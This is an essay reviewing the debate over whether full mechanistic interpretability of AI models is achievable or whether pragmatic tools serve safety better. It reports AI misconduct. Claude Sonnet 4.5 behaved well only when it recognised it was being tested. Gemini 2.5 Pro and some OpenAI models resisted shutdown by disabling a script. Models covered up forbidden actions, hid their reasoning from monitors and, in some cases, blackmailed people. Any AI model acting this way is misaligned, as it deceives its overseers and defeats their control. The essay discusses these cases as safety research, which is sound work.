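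The commenter who thought nobody could rule out hidden structure elsewhere in a network also questioned whether Gao's goal differs from DeepMind's. If researchers can't rule out such structure, they can at most offer a more robust answer than other methods give, and a pragmatic researcher wants that too. The remaining difference is mostly about how long to pursue a method that has not yet beaten simpler ones.

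### Optimism about the tools

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known public case for investing in the field in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described the aim as an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but his concrete goal was weaker. Developers would run a scan very likely to find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, then change the model's training and scan it again to check whether the change had worked. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

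A tool could meet that standard without explaining the whole model. Amodei wrote that interpretability is not "an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes more problems visible. Amodei also hopes to block every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training) instead of finding them one at a time, and completeness matters more for that goal. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model, would be at most 3% of that.

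In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho argues for optimism partly because researchers have complete access to networks. He also expects methods that improve with more computing to advance interpretability as they advanced image recognition and language. He is encouraged by signs of order inside models. For example, researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Others found that language models place numbers along helices, which lets the models add by rotation, much as the small Clock networks do.

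Ho guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers. If so, the lack of a complete account so far is only weak evidence against the goal. The examples of order are weaker support than they seem, because researchers report the structure they recognise and don't know how much they missed. Ho concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people could eventually explain.

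### Why DeepMind's team changed direction

DeepMind's team once had complete reverse engineering as its long-term goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several reasons why even a nearly complete account still seems far away:

- Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and larger ones keep finding concepts that had been hidden in the errors of smaller ones.
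- Networks compensate when researchers remove a part, so experiments give misleading results.
- Models increasingly work as agents. An agent may write thousands of tokens, choose each one partly at random and use outside tools along the way, so explaining one decision can mean following a very long computation.
- Networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for leading models.

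The team suspects that some clear structure drives most of a network's behaviour, but that a long tail of messier rules also matters for performance. Past successes came from explaining the clear structure, and researchers have made little progress on the tail. If this is right, partial explanations will keep improving for a while without approaching completeness.

None of this shows that the goal is impossible. The researchers write that they can't rule it out, and they want ambitious reverse engineering to be one bet among several. Wiblin describes a more pessimistic view in the introduction to an 80,000 Hours interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the team. He says Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

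The team instead proposes choosing a long-term safety goal and then a "proxy task" that researchers can attempt on current models and that would show progress towards the goal. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and others who didn't know the objective tried to discover it. The team thinks it learned little from the first half of its work on autoencoders because it was trying to lower reconstruction error, and nobody knew how useful a lower error was. The GPT-4 autoencoder illustrates the problem because its score depends so heavily on the measure used.

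Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks useful measures, because researchers can make progress on weaker tests of an explanation and then move to the strictest ones, which no technique yet passes. These tests would show whether explanations are becoming more faithful. DeepMind's researchers want to know whether the explanations are also becoming useful, and progress in faithfulness doesn't guarantee progress in usefulness, or the reverse.

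Proxy tasks have their own weakness, which is that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). A lie detector that detects only when a model thinks "I should lie now" could do very well on a test and still miss strategic deception. *balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* endorses DeepMind's change of direction but finds this risk throughout the approach. yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, thinks researchers should "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

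DeepMind's researchers recommend regularly looking for ways a task could diverge from its purpose, and replacing it if it does. They apply this to the hidden-goal exercise, pointing out that the investigators' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so part of the exercise amounted to a sophisticated text search. This self-correction works when someone can eventually find out the right answer, but it is much less reassuring when testers are judging whether a capable model is deceiving them, because nobody may ever learn which verdicts were wrong.

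### Whether complex systems resist explanation from their parts

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue more broadly that AI researchers should start with larger patterns, as scientists usually do when studying systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

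The comparison with the atmosphere shows that high-level explanations can be useful, but not that a low-level one is impossible. Researchers can record every activation in a network, which nobody can do for every molecule in the atmosphere. Goodfire draws the opposite conclusion from biology, where scientists have learned a great deal about complex systems by studying them at several levels.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could reduce a model that fills terabytes to an explanation of about a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, engineers would not have needed such a large model. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. This is a good argument against a short explanation, but an explanation can be very long and still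 count as complete reverse engineering.

Their argument about rare cases is more serious. People explain things by finding general patterns, so they tend to overlook exceptions. Much of a large model's complexity may exist to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and safety problems often arise in unusual situations. DeepMind's picture of a long tail of messy rules is consistent with this. A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised the related possibility that researchers might find a valid explanation for each small region of inputs but none that holds for all of them. In that case, the partial explanations could never be combined into a complete one.

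However, rare cases are also a problem for representation engineering, the approach that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. It finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. A description at that level leaves out even more exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably reply that developers can test directly whether a model behaves safely, but tests can miss rare cases too.

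Critics also point to the field's record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a classifier's answer, barely changed when researchers randomized the weights in some of a network's layers. In the language model BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to share a pattern, but the pattern vanished when researchers used a different dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and found components whose performance declined when the task's format changed slightly.

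These failures justify demanding controls and varied test data. They are weaker evidence against reverse engineering in general, because saliency maps were never meant to reveal a network's algorithm, and the piece predates OpenAI's bracket circuit, which correctly predicted mistakes in other networks. That result is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Hiscott's description of the returns as "roughly nonexistent", though it is still far from a safety benefit.

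### Whether simpler tools do as well

The best example for the pragmatic side comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Researchers recorded the model's activations on a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

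steered activations = activations − strength × (activations for "test" − activations for "real user")

With this change, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the pair of prompts, though researchers had hoped the autoencoders would find cleaner directions for concepts like this one. Nanda wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless here. The success also supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's position, since the change adjusted a pattern across many neurons without explaining any of them.

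But interpreting the 8% requires more understanding than producing it. The model may behave badly when it believes nobody is testing it, or subtracting the vector may have caused the bad behaviour directly because the vector also contains concepts related to misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* considers the second explanation unlikely. It also reports that subtracting several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. The measured rate could therefore depend on which vector researchers choose. Gao hopes mechanistic understanding will remove this kind of ambiguity, although tracing what one vector does would take far less than a complete account.

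In DeepMind's own example, the researchers needed even simpler tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer and was warned that it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was on the same computer, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that clarification.

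This method depends on models writing down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports growing concern that they will do so less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A commenter on Gao's essay imagined the extreme case of a model that encrypts its thoughts and passes every test until it is too late to stop it.

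As models' reasoning becomes less readable, the case for examining their activations grows stronger, but not necessarily the case for explaining all of them, since a simple probe also reads activations. Nanda sees a role for sparse autoencoders mainly when researchers don't yet know what to look for. Unanticipated problems are a large part of what safety researchers worry about, but finding them doesn't require a list of every feature in the model.

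### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic had pursued complete understanding longer and on a larger scale than most groups, so its change of direction in December 2026 is important evidence. Lindsey writes that the team had focused on "fully understanding the mechanisms" of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic describes a similar shift on its team page, from mapping models' internal mechanisms to applying its methods to real models.

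Lindsey first argues that interpretability is needed now. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the company has to explain the causes to the public. Someone who believed that full reverse engineering would eventually work could accept all of these reasons. The team also continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise, including work that describes them at higher levels than individual components.

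The change is therefore not an admission that the goal is impossible. But a team that expected a complete account within a few years would have had a strong reason to keep working towards it, since it would have helped with every future investigation. The change suggests that Anthropic's researchers don't expect a complete account soon enough to help with their current problems.

Some newer tools also bring back the problem of faithfulness. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, but yogesh points out that such a model can hallucinate the thoughts people are trying to monitor. Researchers need another way to check the translation, and the best check would be an account of the computation itself.

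### Whether models change faster than anyone can explain them

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and his dates in *The Urgency of Interpretability* show that interpretability would have difficulty winning it. He thought that systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, but he bet strongly on a reliable "MRI" for AI models only by 2030 to 2035, three to nine years later. He proposed using chip export controls to gain a lead of a year or two over China and spending part of that lead on letting interpretability catch up, which would close only a small part of the gap.

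Both sides cite how quickly models change to support their approach. Gao wants knowledge general enough to apply to new designs, and thinks fully explained small models are a good place to find it. DeepMind's team thinks studying models as small as GPT-2 risks explaining quirks that don't generalise. It expects methods to stay useful longer than most findings about particular models, so it sees a project on a current model as useful mainly for showing which methods work.

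So far, the evidence slightly favours DeepMind. Removing a refusal direction worked on several different models, whereas the Clock explanation fails on some nearly identical networks. But if later research finds that networks share common algorithms despite such differences, Gao's plan would become much more attractive.

Faster AI progress could also help researchers explain neural networks. Another commenter on Gao's essay suggested judging a research programme by where it could lead with ten years of effort and a great deal of AI labour, even if its current results look limited. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, compare methods mostly by what they can do now. This disagreement is hard to settle in advance because it depends on how quickly AI agents improve at explaining circuits.

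### Whether basic science needs an immediate use

A commenter on DeepMind's post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution before Newton and Darwin developed them. If they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years, they might have worked on something else. On this view, requiring every project to have a route to practical benefits discourages the open-ended curiosity behind the most important discoveries.

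DeepMind's researchers accept that this might be true and disagree among themselves about how much undirected work the field should do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they argue that interpretability attracts people who enjoy such work, so the field probably already does more of it than it should. They recommend exploring freely for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that tests the findings, though researchers can continue exploring if they see signs of progress.

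One project they supervised shows how this can work. The researchers compared an ordinary language model with a version trained to reason at length, and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model writes "Wait" and reconsiders. The ordinary model could reconsider fairly well once someone else had written "Wait". When the researchers let the ordinary model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back, the combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This suggests that training had largely taught the model when to use an ability it already had, a discovery about how models reason that didn't require explaining any circuit in full.

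A project that Lindsey mentored fits the two-week rule less well. The team spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's assistant persona is before finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to it. That direction gave the team its first clear test, which was whether strengthening it makes a model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the project might have failed if the team had insisted on a task from the start. They think Lindsey's group can take more risks because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

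The ambitious programme also produced tools that pragmatic researchers now use. DeepMind's post lists the discovery that models plan ahead among interpretability's successes, and Anthropic made it with transcoders built for tracing circuits. If everyone had demanded an immediate use a few years earlier, those tools might have come later or not at all. That is a good reason for some people to keep working on complete explanations, but it doesn't show how many should.

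### What would count against each position

Most of the disagreement is about how much priority full reverse engineering should get. Only Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to denying that it is possible, and even they write that some exploration can continue.

| Position | Is complete reverse engineering possible? | Result that would count against the position |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | Perhaps not, but the payoff justifies trying | A fully explained small language model makes the next one no easier to explain |
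| Amodei | Expects a reliable diagnostic tool, which may not need a complete account | Interpretability tools still miss most hidden flaws in blind tests at the end of 2027 |
| Goodfire | Expects great progress, but the limit is unknown | Explanations stop improving as researchers spend more computing on them |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Probably not, so plans should assume failure | An explanation of a capable model correctly predicts its rare failures |
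| DeepMind's team | Can't rule it out, but it is far out of reach | Reverse engineering beats simple tools on safety tasks, or the simple tools stop working on newer models |
| Anthropic's team | Changed direction first because of present needs | Investigations with partial tools regularly identify the wrong causes |

Some of these results would be much easier to recognise than others. Researchers can already compare a complicated method with a simple one on the same task, and DeepMind's team writes that it would welcome a complicated method that performed better. By contrast, many failures wouldn't necessarily refute Gao's position, because a failed search for an explanation doesn't show that none exists. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about complex networks, so it wouldn't necessarily be refuted by many successes on small ones.

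Amodei's goal has the clearest deadline, but "most model problems" is hard to measure when nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can create a known total by planting flaws in models and asking investigators to find them. In the exercise that Amodei described, several teams found the planted flaw, and some made good use of interpretability tools. Flaws that arise during ordinary training may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a high success rate on such exercises would not fully establish that the goal had been met.
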